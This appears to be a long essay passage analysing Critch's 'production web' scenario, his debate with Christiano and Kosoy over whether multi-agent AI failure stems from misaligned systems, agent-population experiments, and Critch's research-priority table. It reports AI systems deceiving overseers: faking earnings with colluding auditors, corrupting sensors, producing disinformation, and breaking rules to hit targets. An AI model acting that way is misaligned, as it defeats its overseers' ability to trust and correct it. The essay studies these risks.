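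Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) added that step in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. They instructed three models to be either selfish or public-spirited, and had them write strategies for three games and turn the strategies into programs. When the groups' members were fixed, results differed substantially between models. In a shared-resource game with 64 players, for instance, Gemini's public-spirited strategies achieved about half of the possible benefit, while Claude's and GPT's did well.

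The researchers then simulated 512 users who each chose a model and an attitude and tended to copy users who had earned more. The table shows how well the population did after 2,000 rounds of copying, on a scale from the worst possible result (0%) to the best (100%).

| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Paying for a public good | 65% | 4% |
| Paying to prevent a disaster | 57% | 23% |
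| Sharing a resource | 91% | 15% |

In groups of 64, selfish strategies took over in all three games. Selfish GPT strategies were the most common in the first two games, and selfish Claude strategies in the third. Group size had a large effect on the outcome, probably because a small group sometimes consists entirely of cooperators, who then do well enough for others to copy them.

This is the best experimental support for Critch's idea so far. The result was bad even when different agents won, and changing the structure improved it. But the researchers built the loop in by assuming that users copy whoever earns more. Real users may stay with a familiar product or dislike the effort of switching. If selection is weak, differences between models could persist for a long time.

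Selection can also produce outcomes that self-interest can't. In Huynh and colleagues' game, suppose the chance of catastrophe is 90% and five players pay 20 units each over the ten rounds. If the sixth also pays 20, everyone keeps 20. If the sixth pays only 18, the pool is two units short, so the sixth player can expect to keep 2.2 units (a tenth of 22) and the others 2. This isn't an equilibrium, because the sixth player gives up almost 18 units to save two. But that player is now the richest of the six, so anyone who copies the richest player will also pay too little.

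Huynh and colleagues simulated this kind of copying with the payoffs from their experiments. In a population of six agents, copying favored Qwen, and at a 90% risk the group reached its target in 47% of games, compared with 76% for a model picked at random. In populations of about eight or more, copying favored the reliable Gemini model at moderate and high risk. So selection doesn't always lead to a race to the bottom, and whether it does can depend on the number of competitors.

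A list of incentives would miss all of this, which is a good reason to want more than the two-firm game. It's a weaker reason to want a new concept, since evolutionary game theory already studies what happens when successful strategies spread. The RAAP concept is more useful as advice. Someone who suspects competition is causing a problem can check whether the problem would still happen with different competitors, and what would bring it back if somebody stopped it.

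Researchers could answer both questions with a small change to the fishing experiment. After each year, they could refill the lake and replace the lowest earner with a copy of the highest. If lakes that started with DeepSeek-V3 and lakes that started with GPT-4o-mini ended up with similar catches, competition would have made the starting models irrelevant. If the catches stayed different, the process would depend on its agents. The researchers could then put a careful model back into an overfished lake and see whether the overfishing returned.

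### A request from 2021

One commenter on Critch's post asked for a study of a single RAAP that would explain its causes, give evidence that it exists, and show how it affects different accounts of AI risk. The commenter also wondered whether the stories contained one RAAP or a web of them. For example, besides the pressure to produce, there might be a separate pressure to pursue whatever is easiest to measure.

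No published study appears to have done all of this for a real industry. Willis and colleagues come closest, but they simulated their industry. Human review of software would be a good case to study, since it has already declined at the company He and colleagues studied. Researchers would need to follow many competing companies and find some that kept human review for reasons unrelated to competition, such as a legal settlement. They could then see whether those companies lost customers, and whether they dropped review once they were free to. If those companies kept review and did as well as their competitors, competition probably didn't make the others drop it.

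## Is any single AI system in the story misaligned?

Calling the production web a bargaining failure implies that each company's AI is doing its job and that the problem comes from how the companies interact. Vanessa Kosoy disagreed in a comment on Critch's post, arguing that the AI systems in the stories don't serve the goals of the people who own and use them, so they are misaligned in the same way as the single rogue AI of more familiar stories. Paul Christiano took the same view and debated it with Critch at length.

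If Kosoy and Christiano are right, solving single-single alignment would remove most of the danger, however many companies there were.

### The case against the companies

Their argument comes down to six steps:

1. An AI system is aligned with its principal if it is trying to do what the principal wants.
2. Each company's AI works for the company's shareholders.
3. The shareholders want to stay alive and to spend what their companies earn.
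4. At the end of the story, the companies control enormous resources while their shareholders run out of food and water.
5. An aligned AI in that position would use some of the resources to keep its shareholders alive.
6. None of the companies' AI systems does this, so none of them is aligned.

Christiano thought competition explained why the companies produce so much, but not why their owners never get any of it. An aligned company would also automate, join the network of automated companies and produce as efficiently as it could, but it would then pay its shareholders.

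He also asked where the companies got their goal of maximizing production, and saw two possibilities. Somebody who valued production as a means to something else may have handed control to a system that valued it for its own sake, which would be an alignment failure. Or the companies may have together become a new kind of agent with its own goals. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* doesn't describe such an agent.

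Critch asked Kosoy to name one decision in the stories that showed a badly misaligned system, so that he could explain how a well-aligned system might have made it. The obvious place to look is the end of the story, where the companies can still build and power factories, so they could presumably also build desalination plants. Christiano asked Critch to describe concretely how an aligned company would try and fail to secure water for its owners.

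### How aligned is aligned?

Critch answered that Christiano was treating alignment as something a system either has or lacks. He preferred to treat it as a matter of degree, partly because alignment researchers are likely to make systems more aligned without ever making one perfect. He thought it was unsafe to round a number close to 1 up to 1, because 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero.

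In his version, an automated chief executive starts out well aligned. The meetings that boards give up to keep pace with rivals are alignment check-ins, where the board corrects the chief executive's decisions. The chief executive may warn that without them its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely. The board tells it to go ahead anyway, and the companies gradually become less aligned with human values.

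Critch mostly accepts that the companies are misaligned by the end of the story. He said he would have called them "imperfectly aligned" but was happy to use Christiano's word. He disagrees about the cause. In his account, people knowingly gave up some alignment at each step because they feared falling behind.

Christiano accepted that alignment could be a matter of degree, but he thought these systems would score very badly. To him, a system that keeps its board happy from day to day while drifting away from what the board really wants was a central example of misalignment. He compared it to someone who takes your things, won't return them when you ask, and can be stopped only if you check every day. He said this would happen if researchers made no progress on alignment and companies used existing machine learning anyway.

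Suppose a board tells its human chief executive to stop asking for approval. A good executive would still try to do what the board would have approved, and would sometimes guess wrong, while a bad one would start doing whatever the board used to forbid. Critch's account fits the good executive if the wrong guesses add up over thousands of decisions. But a good executive would also warn the board if the guesses were leading toward everyone's death, even though the board no longer had to approve decisions.

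Another commenter asked why the automated chief executives wouldn't go further. Each could tell its board what was likely to happen if the world kept accelerating and suggest ways to coordinate. Many would reach the same conclusion independently, so a company that approached its rivals would find some already looking for an agreement. Carl Shulman made a similar argument about governments and their AI advisers.

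Critch said that an aligned system isn't automatically good at bargaining, and Christiano agreed. But failing to reach an agreement is different from never proposing one. The chief executives in Critch's account warn their boards about lower alignment, which is much vaguer than warning them that the shareholders will die.

### How hard are the check-ins?

One commenter suggested that Critch and Christiano were imagining different kinds of check-in. If a single team can do a check-in in a couple of days, a system that needs it is only slightly misaligned. But if a check-in takes a large part of the effort that went into training the system, the system is badly misaligned without it. The commenter guessed that Christiano expected check-ins to become much harder as AI improved, while Critch expected them to stay fairly easy but still become too expensive.

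A check-in can delay more deals as a company speeds up, even if the check-in itself takes no more work. Suppose a company waits two days each month while its board reviews the chief executive's plans. The wait delays two deals if the company makes one a day, and two thousand if it makes a thousand a day.

The company could keep trading during the review, though, by letting the chief executive make routine deals and pausing only those that would be hard to undo, such as buying a river or handing control to a new AI system. This would be much cheaper than stopping all trading, but it depends on the chief executive being honest about which deals are hard to undo.

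### Who are the shareholders?

The argument against the companies assumes that serving shareholders is a clear goal. A commenter pointed out that companies usually try to raise the value of their shares, which isn't the same as benefiting the people who hold them. A company can raise its share price by polluting its shareholders' air, or by making its customers dependent on it and then exploiting them, and some of those customers will be shareholders.

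The commenter's third example involved people who own shares in competing companies. Suppose you have $100 in each of two rivals. If one makes its shares 10% more valuable by driving the other out of business, you end up with $110 instead of $200, even though the surviving company's chief executive has done well by the usual measure.

Critch's story is more plausible because an AI system could do exactly what a company's managers ask, without misunderstanding anyone, and still harm the company's shareholders.

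But it also supports Christiano's view. Many people hold funds that own shares in most large companies. If every automated chief executive served its shareholders' interests, many would be serving the same people and would have little reason to race each other. The race in Critch's story requires chief executives who serve the share price instead, or companies whose owners don't overlap, such as investors in rival countries.

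### Could every system be aligned?

Kosoy conceded that AI systems aligned with different users could interact badly, like people who overuse a shared resource, and that designing them differently might prevent this. Critch replied that this was what he meant. Kosoy's complaint was that the stories didn't show it.

Another commenter gave an example in which two mostly aligned AI systems cause a disaster. Each system cares 90% about human values and 10% about controlling resources. They compete, each choosing its best response to the other, and in the only equilibrium they make the Earth uninhabitable.

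This is hard to construct with only two systems, because each would have to do so much of the damage itself. It is easier with more. Suppose human well-being starts at 100 points and *n* systems share the world. A system that grabs resources gains 20 points for itself and lowers human well-being by 100/*n* points. If the system gives human well-being a weight of *w* and its own resources a weight of 1 − *w*, it will hold back only if *w* is at least 20/(20 + 100/*n*).

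| Number of systems | Well-being lost when one grabs | Weight on well-being needed for restraint |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 points | 29% |
| 100 | 1 point | 95.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 points | 99.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001 points | 99.9995% |

So two systems that each give human well-being a weight of 90% would leave the resources alone, while a hundred such systems would destroy everything. This supports Critch's claim that it's dangerous to treat a highly aligned system as perfectly aligned. If the systems could make a binding agreement to hold back, each one that gave human well-being a weight of more than about 17% would prefer to do so.

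The 10% could also come from the owners. If each owner cares mostly about humanity and a little about getting ahead, a perfectly aligned AI will grab resources on its owner's behalf. The world then ends up with nothing even though no system is misaligned. The example leaves out governments, which could punish anyone who grabs resources, but it shows that the outcome Kosoy missed in the stories is possible.

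The commenter doubted the original example for two reasons. First, many people picture an aligned AI as one that does what it expects people to approve of, and such a system would join a ruinous competition only if it thought people would approve. Second, a system that bargains badly should be bad at acquiring resources, because it would waste them on fights. Critch's story therefore needs systems that bargain well over materials and factories but badly over human survival.

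### What does it cost to keep human values?

In Critch's story, company boards drop their check-ins to avoid falling behind. Christiano thought companies could easily afford to look after people. He estimated that if an investor saved 95% of income while others saved 99%, the investor's share of the economy would fall by about half as the economy grew 10,000-fold.

The exact figure depends on how saving affects growth. An economy that grows 10,000-fold doubles about 13.3 times. If the investor's share is multiplied by 95/99 with each doubling, it ends at (95/99)^13.3, or about 58% of its starting value. If growth is instead proportional to saving, the share ends at 69%. Both results favor Christiano's side of the argument slightly more than his own estimate did.

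The result is much more sensitive to the savings rate. If growth is proportional to saving, someone who saved 75% would end with 11% of their starting share. Someone who saved 25%, which Christiano gave as the current world average, would end with 0.1%.

People could, however, spend a smaller fraction of their income as it grows. Suppose a community lives on its investment returns and starts out spending 75% of them. It never raises its spending, and it reinvests the rest at the same rate of return as everyone else. The community's share falls to 33% of its starting level while the whole economy grows tenfold, but only to 27% while the economy grows another thousandfold. By then the community is about 2,700 times richer than when it started.

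This gives each of them part of what he wanted. Almost all of the community's loss comes early, as Critch expected, when its spending is still a large part of its income.

But even after losing two-thirds of its share, the community is more than three times as rich as before. It would be in danger only if a smaller share left it unable to protect what it owned. Christiano thought competition would do most of its harm this way, through war between groups with different savings rates or through insecure property rights, so he wanted to discuss the treaties that people, or aligned machines acting for them, would try to arrange. Critch agreed that such wars were a danger.

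Christiano's calculation also depends on people's needs staying cheap. He mentioned that a livable environment could become very expensive compared with the rest of the economy, but he didn't find any version of this plausible. Critch's ending seems to require some version of it, since water and farmland run out.

### The subculture that others copy

Critch explained the early advantage more fully by pointing to the subculture that puts efficient business ahead of human values and that people in a rival culture end up copying. The subculture's members are misaligned with humanity, but their technology is aligned with them.

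The copying fills the world with organizations that share a simple goal. They can cooperate easily with each other, and they have a reason to hide how powerful they are becoming until it's too late to stop them.

Here Critch drew on Wei Dai, another writer on AI alignment, who had suggested that groups with unified values may outcompete groups with mixed values because they coordinate better. For example, researchers who share their users' goals can give results away, while researchers with different goals may hold them back to get a better price. Critch called this dynamic an important RAAP and a theme of the production web as he intended it.

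Christiano didn't think Dai's argument fit the story, because the companies in a production web compete with each other for profit. They don't give up profit to help other companies just because they also value production. A company that freely shared its inventions with its rivals would fall behind, just as a company that cared about people would.

He asked how, for example, widget industries in the United States and China would cooperate with each other better than the two countries do, and why competition would favor the companies that cooperated. American companies that gave their methods to Chinese ones would lose business, while those that charged for them would be doing what the United States wanted anyway.

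Critch replied that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both would benefit. This does happen. If a mining company and a robot maker are both monopolies and each adds a markup, the high final price drives away customers. With a straight-line demand curve, the two together earn only three-quarters of what they would if they agreed on the most profitable final price. But companies that care about people could make the same agreement and spend the extra profit on their owners, so the example doesn't explain why companies that ignore people would win.

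He also said that the parts of a company that are best at bargaining would be selected for speed and simplicity, and would be less aligned with human survival than the company as a whole. They would gradually take over the company while always doing what seemed good for it at the time. He then said he planned to write a new post about the main confusions. The exchange ended without the widget industry example Christiano had asked for.

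Critch mentioned in passing what may be the most promising mechanism. He expected companies to bargain successfully over simple goals, such as production, and to fail over complicated ones, such as protecting human values. A contract for 1,000 tons of steel is easy to write, and both sides can tell whether the steel arrived, but a contract to preserve good relationships between parents and children is much harder to write or enforce. Companies would therefore make many more deals about steel, even if all of them cared more about children.

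This would mean that automated trade improved steel production much faster than it improved anything harder to measure, which is a weaker claim than Critch's and easier to believe. It wouldn't give companies that ignore people an advantage in making steel.

### Is the disagreement about words?

Several readers thought Critch and Christiano were describing the same danger. One said the difference between the production web and Christiano's failure stories was "just semantic". Another saw the same pattern in the production web and in the slow decline Christiano described in *What failure looks like*. In both, people give AI systems goals that work well at first but diverge from what people want as the systems become more capable.

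Critch sometimes came close to agreeing. Using Christiano's terms, he described the web as a whole as misaligned with humanity, and each part as aligned enough with the people around it that they let it continue. He added that people would be setting too low a bar. Christiano also expected a low bar, because he thought many customers would be reasonably happy with misaligned systems that pleased the board and passed every audit people could understand. Commercial pressure might therefore not make AI safe, in his view.

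Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, had already blurred the distinction in *Misalignment and Misuse* (2020). In her example, Bob knowingly accepts a deal in which he gets a great business and the AI gets the future. The deal required both a misaligned AI and Bob's misuse of it.

Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* makes his position clearer with specific bad decisions. An AI financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory's AI colludes with the auditors to report fake earnings. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city as long as the messages coming out of it are reassuring.

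People respond by penalizing the systems for each deception they discover, adding cameras, and auditing the auditors. The systems learn to avoid anything people might later discover. "Outer" in the title refers to this kind of fault, in which a system learns the goal its training rewards, but the training rewards the wrong thing.

A reader asked Christiano which machines in the story were misaligned. He answered that all of them were, because each one looks for plans that people will judge to be good afterward. The machines find such plans, and people lose control because no machine was trying to give them what they actually wanted. He said the story was not about helpful machines whose efforts went wrong when they interacted.

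So Christiano and Critch disagree about something other than wording. In Christiano's story, someone could point to the AI that wrote a false earnings report, ask why it chose that report, and try to change its motives. In Critch's, someone could look at every decision and find a board that had approved it or a chief executive that had followed instructions. The production web story describes too few specific decisions for a reader to tell which account fits it.

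### Can people stay in control by watching?

A commenter suggested that the real disagreement was about "AI Safety via Constant Vigilance". In this approach, AI systems honestly pursue some complicated measure of profit or approval instead of what people want, and people keep them under control indefinitely by reducing competition, building good institutions and watching closely. The commenter thought Critch believed this could work in at least some circumstances, while Christiano believed it would nearly always be easier to fix the systems.

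*Another (outer) alignment failure story* looks like a case against vigilance. People in it watch carefully, and this works for a while. Then the world becomes so complicated that they have to rely on AI systems to watch for them. They train some of these systems to find frightening problems, but these can always produce a frightening story, so people stop listening. Eventually, AI systems corrupt the sensors and leave no trace in any report.

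However, Christiano didn't offer this story as his forecast. He made alignment harder, society more competent and the outcome worse than he expected, and placed the story at about the 10th to 20th percentile on each. The story shows how vigilance could fail, but gives little reason to think it usually would. He also thought the story would be much less frightening if events moved more slowly, because people would have more time to solve the problems.

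Companies also have to stay vigilant under competitive pressure. The check-ins in Critch's story are a form of vigilance, and the company boards give them up. If he is right about that, vigilance can work only after companies have agreed to maintain it, so the two approaches depend on each other more than the commenter's description suggests.

### Which description fits real systems?

Christiano said during the exchange that each system in Critch's story could do something much better for its principal, knows this, and doesn't care. This gives a useful test. If a system could have served its principal better while every other system carried on as before, the fault lies at least partly in that system; otherwise, it lies in how the systems interact.

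In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to compete for the approval of simulated audiences. The models learned from the sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts that won. In the sales experiment, a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing. In the election experiment, a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation. The models produced this content even though El and Zou had told them to be truthful.

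By Christiano's test, these models are misaligned if the seller meant the instruction, since each could have told the truth without anyone else's cooperation. But a seller who cares more about sales than honesty may be satisfied with them, and then it is the customers who are harmed. Competition also supplied the training signal, as Critch would expect. Critch's account is more useful for explaining how the models became dishonest, and Christiano's for identifying what had gone wrong with them by the end. The experiment doesn't show whether rivals were necessary, since a monopolist that trained a model only to increase sales might make it dishonest too.

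*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to separating the AI's share of the blame from the principal's. It gives AI agents 40 workplace tasks, each with a performance target that the agent can reach by breaking a legal, ethical or safety rule. Each task has two versions. In one, the instructions demand the result in a way that effectively orders the agent to cheat. In the other, the agent is only under pressure to meet the target.

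Violation rates across the 12 models ranged from 1.3% to 71.4%, with nine models between 30% and 50%. When Li and colleagues asked separately, the models often recognized their actions as unethical. This resembles Christiano's description of systems that know better and don't care. The range also suggests that pressure alone doesn't determine what an AI does, because one model almost always resisted it.

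Companies might not choose that model, though. If a model that breaks rules meets its targets more often, managers who see only those results may prefer it without knowing why it does so well. Simulations by Willis and colleagues, in which users copied whoever had earned the most, suggest how selfish strategies could spread this way even when better-behaved models are available.

In the experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, AI-run households drained a shared reserve of electricity, with no obvious culprit. A household that cut back alone would have left more electricity for the others to take, and might have had less power itself. This is much closer to what Critch had in mind, but the households couldn't talk to each other, so the experiment can't show whether aligned systems would fail to reach an agreement if they could discuss one.

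The evidence so far fits Christiano's description of individual systems better than Critch's. Current models will cheat to meet a target even when nobody tells them to and no rival companies are involved. Critch's account is more convincing about the people who choose the models. The software company that He and colleagues studied let human review decline while it pursued a public target for output, and nothing in their findings suggests that an AI tricked anyone into it.

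## Which research did Critch think would help most, and was the ranking right?

If the danger comes partly from AI systems and partly from the people who choose them, a new researcher has to decide which to work on. Critch gave his answer in a survey in November 2020, four months before the stories. He scored ten existing fields of AI research on how much a contribution would help prevent human extinction or something comparably bad. He also scored how much a researcher would learn about the problem by working in each field, and how neglected the field had been in 2015, was in 2020 and would be in 2030. The scores are out of 10, and he called them entirely subjective.

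| Field | What researchers work on | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect in 2015, 2020, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Making an AI system's reasoning understandable to people | 8 | 6 | 8, 6, 2 |
| Accountability | Holding people and institutions responsible for what their AI does | 8 | 3 | 8, 7, 5 |
| Computational social choice | Algorithms that combine many people's preferences into one decision | 7 | 7 | 7, 5, 4 |
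| Human-robot interaction | How people and machines work together | 6 | 7 | 5, 4, 3 |
| Fairness | Keeping automated decisions fair, by various definitions | 6 | 5 | 7, 3, 2 |
| Side-effect minimization | Stopping AI from doing damage on the way to its goal | 4 | 4 | 6, 5, 4 |
| Agent foundations | The theory of what agents are and how they decide | 3 | 8 | 9, 8, 7 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | Training several AI systems in a shared environment | 2 | 6 | 5, 4, 0 |
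| Preference learning | Teaching AI what people want | 1 | 4 | 5, 1, 0 |
| Out-of-distribution robustness | Keeping AI reliable in conditions unlike its training | 1 | 4 | 5, 3, 1 |

Two ideas explain most of the ranking. Companies will pay for whatever they need to sell products, and governments find it easier to demand something once researchers have shown it's possible.

### What companies will fund anyway

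Critch had no objection to AI that is reliable or that does what people want, but he thought companies had their own reasons to fund research on both. A delivery robot that fails in snow won't sell in Norway, and advertisers have always wanted to know what their customers like. If companies will fund this research anyway, an extra contribution mostly brings their products to market sooner, which leaves governments less time to agree on treaties. Critch thought the same of alignment research in general, and he apologized to anyone this offended when he posted it on a forum devoted to alignment.

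Multi-agent reinforcement learning scored slightly higher. Critch expected companies to use it mainly to run fleets of fast-moving machines that might endanger people. He liked the part of the field that trains AI systems separately and looks for ways to get them to cooperate even when they compete. But machines that cooperate well with each other could leave people out.

The score of 3 for agent foundations is an average of good and bad effects. A better theory of decisions might help people build safer institutions, or it might help advertisers manipulate the public. One reader pointed out that the table doesn't distinguish a field with mixed effects from one with little effect.

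### What governments might ask for

Critch's highest scores depend on what he calls **governance demands**, which are social and political pressures for AI to have or avoid some effect on society as a whole, such as "AI should be fair." Customers can pay for a faster phone, but people who want fair elections usually need a law or a professional standard, and lawmakers hesitate to require something that looks impossible.

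Companies can more easily say that nobody could meet a public demand when the method for meeting it is ten years away than when it is one year away. So Critch wanted computer scientists to guess what the public would demand over the next 10 to 30 years and start publishing solutions early. He added that they shouldn't exaggerate how complete the solutions were, even to help the cause.

The history of car exhaust partly supports him. In 1970, Congress ordered cuts of about 90% in the main pollutants from new cars, and American carmakers said they couldn't meet the deadline. Honda then built an engine that met the standard for 1975, which made the carmakers' claim much harder to believe. But Congress had acted before that engine existed, so lawmakers don't always wait for the technology needed to meet a standard.

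On accountability, Critch compared AI companies with drug companies. A drug company needs certification before it can make a synthetic virus, has to follow standard safety procedures, and must let outsiders check that it does. In 2020, a technology company could build a dangerous AI system with little more than its own rules and a promise not to release it. Critch hoped that researchers who worried about unaccountable products would start to worry about unaccountable companies too.

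Critch gave interpretability a high score, which is surprising because he thought single-single alignment was inadequate, and interpretability usually concerns one system and the people studying it. His main reason for the score was that companies and countries that rely heavily on AI could become incomprehensible to each other. If two governments can't tell what each other's AI is doing, neither has much reason to believe the other's promise to slow down.

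Social choice addresses a problem that remains even if everyone is honest. Suppose three equal groups of voters must decide what to do with a valley. The first group ranks farms first, then housing, then forest. The second prefers housing, then forest, then farms, and the third prefers forest, then farms, then housing. Two-thirds of the voters prefer farms to housing, two-thirds prefer housing to forest, and two-thirds prefer forest to farms. Whatever an AI system chose, a majority would prefer another option.

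Critch expected this sort of problem to become urgent once companies could make powerful AI that served individual customers well. They would sell it widely, and society would become too fast and complicated for people to monitor. People would then need algorithms to hold other algorithms accountable, and would have to agree on the principles those algorithms enforced, which he called an "algorithmic social contract". He didn't want computer scientists to write this contract from scratch, since he thought existing laws were much better than most of the replacements computer scientists proposed.

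Readers questioned whether a lack of research was what held governments back. One had worked for a company that made medical equipment, some of it with AI. Regulators there required a record of every step in development and could keep a product off the market if they weren't satisfied. The reader's point was that regulators could require the same of other powerful AI without any new technology. The state laws passed since then fit this objection well. California, New York and Illinois have asked AI developers for safety frameworks, incident reports or audits, none of which needed a breakthrough in interpretability.

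Another reader thought Critch trusted governance demands too much, because regulators can end up protecting established companies from new competitors and the public can demand rules for things it doesn't understand. Critch, who had praised the European Union's data protection law, replied that he valued it mainly for starting a process in which governments decide what technology companies may do, and that people could improve the details later. He also thought imperfect research on fairness was useful because people fight less when things are fairer.

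### A sum that supports the lowest score

Critch correctly calculates that 99.99994% confidence in each of a million AI operations gives only about 55% confidence that all of them will succeed. The calculation doesn't require failures to be independent, as long as each percentage is the confidence one would have after seeing all the earlier operations succeed.

A related figure is too low by a factor of ten. Critch writes that to keep total damage below 100 units, each of the million operations can cause at most 0.00001 units on average. The correct limit is 0.0001.

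Testing alone can't provide this much confidence. Suppose engineers know nothing about a system, treat every failure rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, and then run it 1,000 times without an accident. By a rule that goes back to Pierre-Simon Laplace, the chance that the next million runs will all be safe is 1,001 divided by 1,001,001, or about 0.1%. Engineers usually know much more than this about what they have built, but they can't have learned it from the 1,000 tests.

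The calculation also assumes that conditions stay the same. If they change, the engineers need to know whether a system that was safe in testing will be safe in the new conditions, which is what researchers in out-of-distribution robustness study. Critch used this connection to explain why the field was educational. Paul Christiano drew a stronger conclusion from it. He thought that if the field aimed to solve the problem in Critch's own example, Critch needed to explain why progress on it would be worth so little.

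### Would better reliability only bring deployment forward?

Critch reasoned that companies release a product once it is reliable enough. Christiano thought they also consider other qualities, such as speed, and might trade some of one for more of another.

Suppose, for example, that a product scores 50 for both reliability and speed, and each score rises by 10 points a year. Research then adds 10 points to reliability.

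| When the company releases the product | Without the research | With the research |
|---|---|---|
| When reliability reaches 90 | After 4 years, with reliability of 90 | After 3 years, with reliability of 90 |
| When reliability and speed add up to 180 | After 4 years, with reliability of 90 | After 3.5 years, with reliability of 95 |

If Critch is right, the research makes the product arrive a year sooner without making it safer, whereas Christiano's view implies that the product arrives half a year sooner and is safer.

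Christiano later pointed out that the production web story seems to support his view, since companies in it knowingly accept less aligned AI to help them compete. Critch answered that the companies would still require some reliability, but only enough to gain an advantage, not enough to keep humanity safe. They did not pursue the point further, partly because much of the evidence was confidential company information.

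Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who wrote a newsletter about the field, accepted Critch's aim of meeting governance demands but argued that it was a reason to favor preference learning and robustness, the two fields Critch ranked lowest. Shah expected most demands to be vague. If a law says that AI must not trick people into thinking it is human, engineers first have to work out which behavior counts as tricking someone and train the system to avoid it, which is very close to preference learning. They then have to make sure the system still avoids that behavior in situations nobody tested, which takes robustness.

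The most convincing criticism of the ranking is probably that a company can't comply with a government's demand for fairness if it doesn't know how to train a fair system. It is convincing because it doesn't depend on Christiano's assumptions about when companies release products. Critch could answer that companies would fund the research anyway, but they are more likely to fund research on systems that please their customers than on systems that protect people who aren't customers.

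Christiano also objected that Critch had overlooked the simplest reason to work on alignment, which is that it lets developers keep their AI systems from trying to do things nobody wants. Critch had mentioned only two uses for alignment research. It could serve as a metaphor for aligning technology with humanity, or people could use its solutions directly to govern powerful AI designed to make the world safer. Critch thought the second use was too close to taking over the world. Christiano disliked takeovers too, but said that an aligned system could instead help people negotiate.

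### Is multi-agent learning worth 2 or 7?

In the survey, Critch gave multi-agent reinforcement learning 2 out of 10 for what an average contribution would do to the world and 6 out of 10 for what researchers could learn. He later recommended it in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* as a promising place for people worried about extinction to start. This is mostly compatible with the low score, because the recommendation is about what researchers could learn. But in the comments he also said that the stories justified research on multi-agent learning, social choice, fairness or transparency, and that he had heavily promoted all of these in the survey. For multi-agent reinforcement learning, that is a generous description of the 2 he gave its average contribution.

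Another problem is that the fields overlap. A reader who was studying how to get AI systems to cooperate by choosing the right voting rule asked whether this counted as multi-agent learning or social choice. It was plainly both, so the same project could score 2 or 7 depending on which field it was counted under.

Christiano was surprised by the size of that gap and would have ranked the fields differently. He thought the best ways to help society cope with AI were to improve its institutions directly and to make AI better at tasks that help guide society. Neither, in his view, was much like computational social choice, and computer scientists might not be the best people to do either. Critch thought Christiano was underestimating technical work. He cited blockchains as an invention that had changed how people cooperate, though he acknowledged that the example was modest.

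By 2021, Critch was presenting the ranking as advice for newcomers. He thought the next talented person who cared about extinction would do more good by working on problems involving many people and many AI systems than by working on alignment, though he didn't want Christiano or anyone else to quit alignment research. Christiano thought alignment was still neglected enough for a few extra people to make a large difference, especially since a field can't grow overnight when companies suddenly need it.

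Shah also slightly favored alignment, but he guessed that the choice mattered less than which subject a person found more interesting. Critch enthusiastically agreed. This is sensible career advice, but it's hard to reconcile with a table in which some fields are rated eight times as helpful as others.

### Could aligned AI do the cooperation research itself?

Vanessa Kosoy and Carl Shulman raised an objection that, if correct, would make much of the cooperation research unnecessary. If people solve single-single alignment, meaning they can build AI that reliably does what its owner wants, they can ask a sufficiently clever AI to work out how AI systems should cooperate. Kosoy added that even an uncooperative system would have a reason to redesign itself if it saw some chance that others would do the same. She wanted more research on the question but thought it plausible that solving single-single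 alignment would be enough.

Critch had already called leaving social choice to future AI "a terrible idea" in the survey. If people don't understand the subject themselves, they can't tell whether the AI's answers are reasonable.

How serious this is depends on the task. If an AI designs a device for detecting secret data centers, people can test it by building a data center and trying to hide it. But if the AI proposes a rule for weighing Norway's interests against Nigeria's, no experiment will show whether the rule is right. People could therefore delegate much of the engineering behind an agreement, but they would need to understand for themselves what the agreement should achieve.

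Critch also doubted that giving everyone a loyal AI would make society safer. Two neighbors in a dispute over a fence might settle it sooner if each had an excellent lawyer, or they might fight it to the highest court. He wanted AI to be transparent and visibly fair from the beginning, so that people would have less to fight over. He preferred this to building systems that fit badly into society and hoping they would improve themselves because their users would prefer it.

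Another reader thought alignment might have to come first anyway, because an AI that helps two people write a contract under rules set by a third has to understand what each of them wants.

Shulman's point about timing is harder to answer. He thought the most important coordination problems would arise early, among people still developing AI. Nobody could delegate these problems to clever aligned systems, which wouldn't exist yet, but training software agents to cooperate wouldn't help much either. Interpretability and accountability might help, because rival developers need some way to check each other's promises. This is a good argument for Critch's two highest scores, even though Shulman was criticizing his priorities.

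### How do the 2030 forecasts look in 2026?

The forecasts are hard to grade because the neglect scores have no unit. Critch says he would have scored human-robot interaction 4, 3 and 2 if he were judging by the size of the field. He gave it 5, 4 and 3 because he wanted nearly all AI researchers to move into it.

Critch was right about preference learning, though that was an easy forecast. Within about two years, companies were using people's ratings of different answers to train chatbots, and the method soon became standard. Interpretability has also moved in the direction he expected, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all had teams working on it. Critch warned that he might lose enthusiasm for this work if it became mainly commercial or military.

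Critch's forecast that multi-agent reinforcement learning would not be neglected at all looks less certain. Many researchers now study groups of AI agents, but often without training the agents together. Piatti and colleagues, Huynh and colleagues, and Willis and colleagues all prompted existing language models instead. Critch seems to have been right that interest in the subject would grow, but he may not have been right about the technique.

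AI companies have shown some interest in social choice. In 2023, Anthropic and a nonprofit asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for an AI system, then trained a model to follow the results. This is far less than an algorithmic social contract, so Critch's expectation that the area would be moderately neglected seems reasonable.

On accountability, politicians moved faster than researchers. In 2020, Critch wrote that almost no public rules governed what a company could develop in its own laboratory. Several American states now have such rules, so he correctly anticipated the demand for them. But he expected technical research to help make them acceptable, and it's not clear that it did.

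### The turn to healthcare

Critch's career has since moved away from all ten fields. He now runs a company called Encultured AI alongside part-time research at Berkeley. In October 2024 he explained why in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*.

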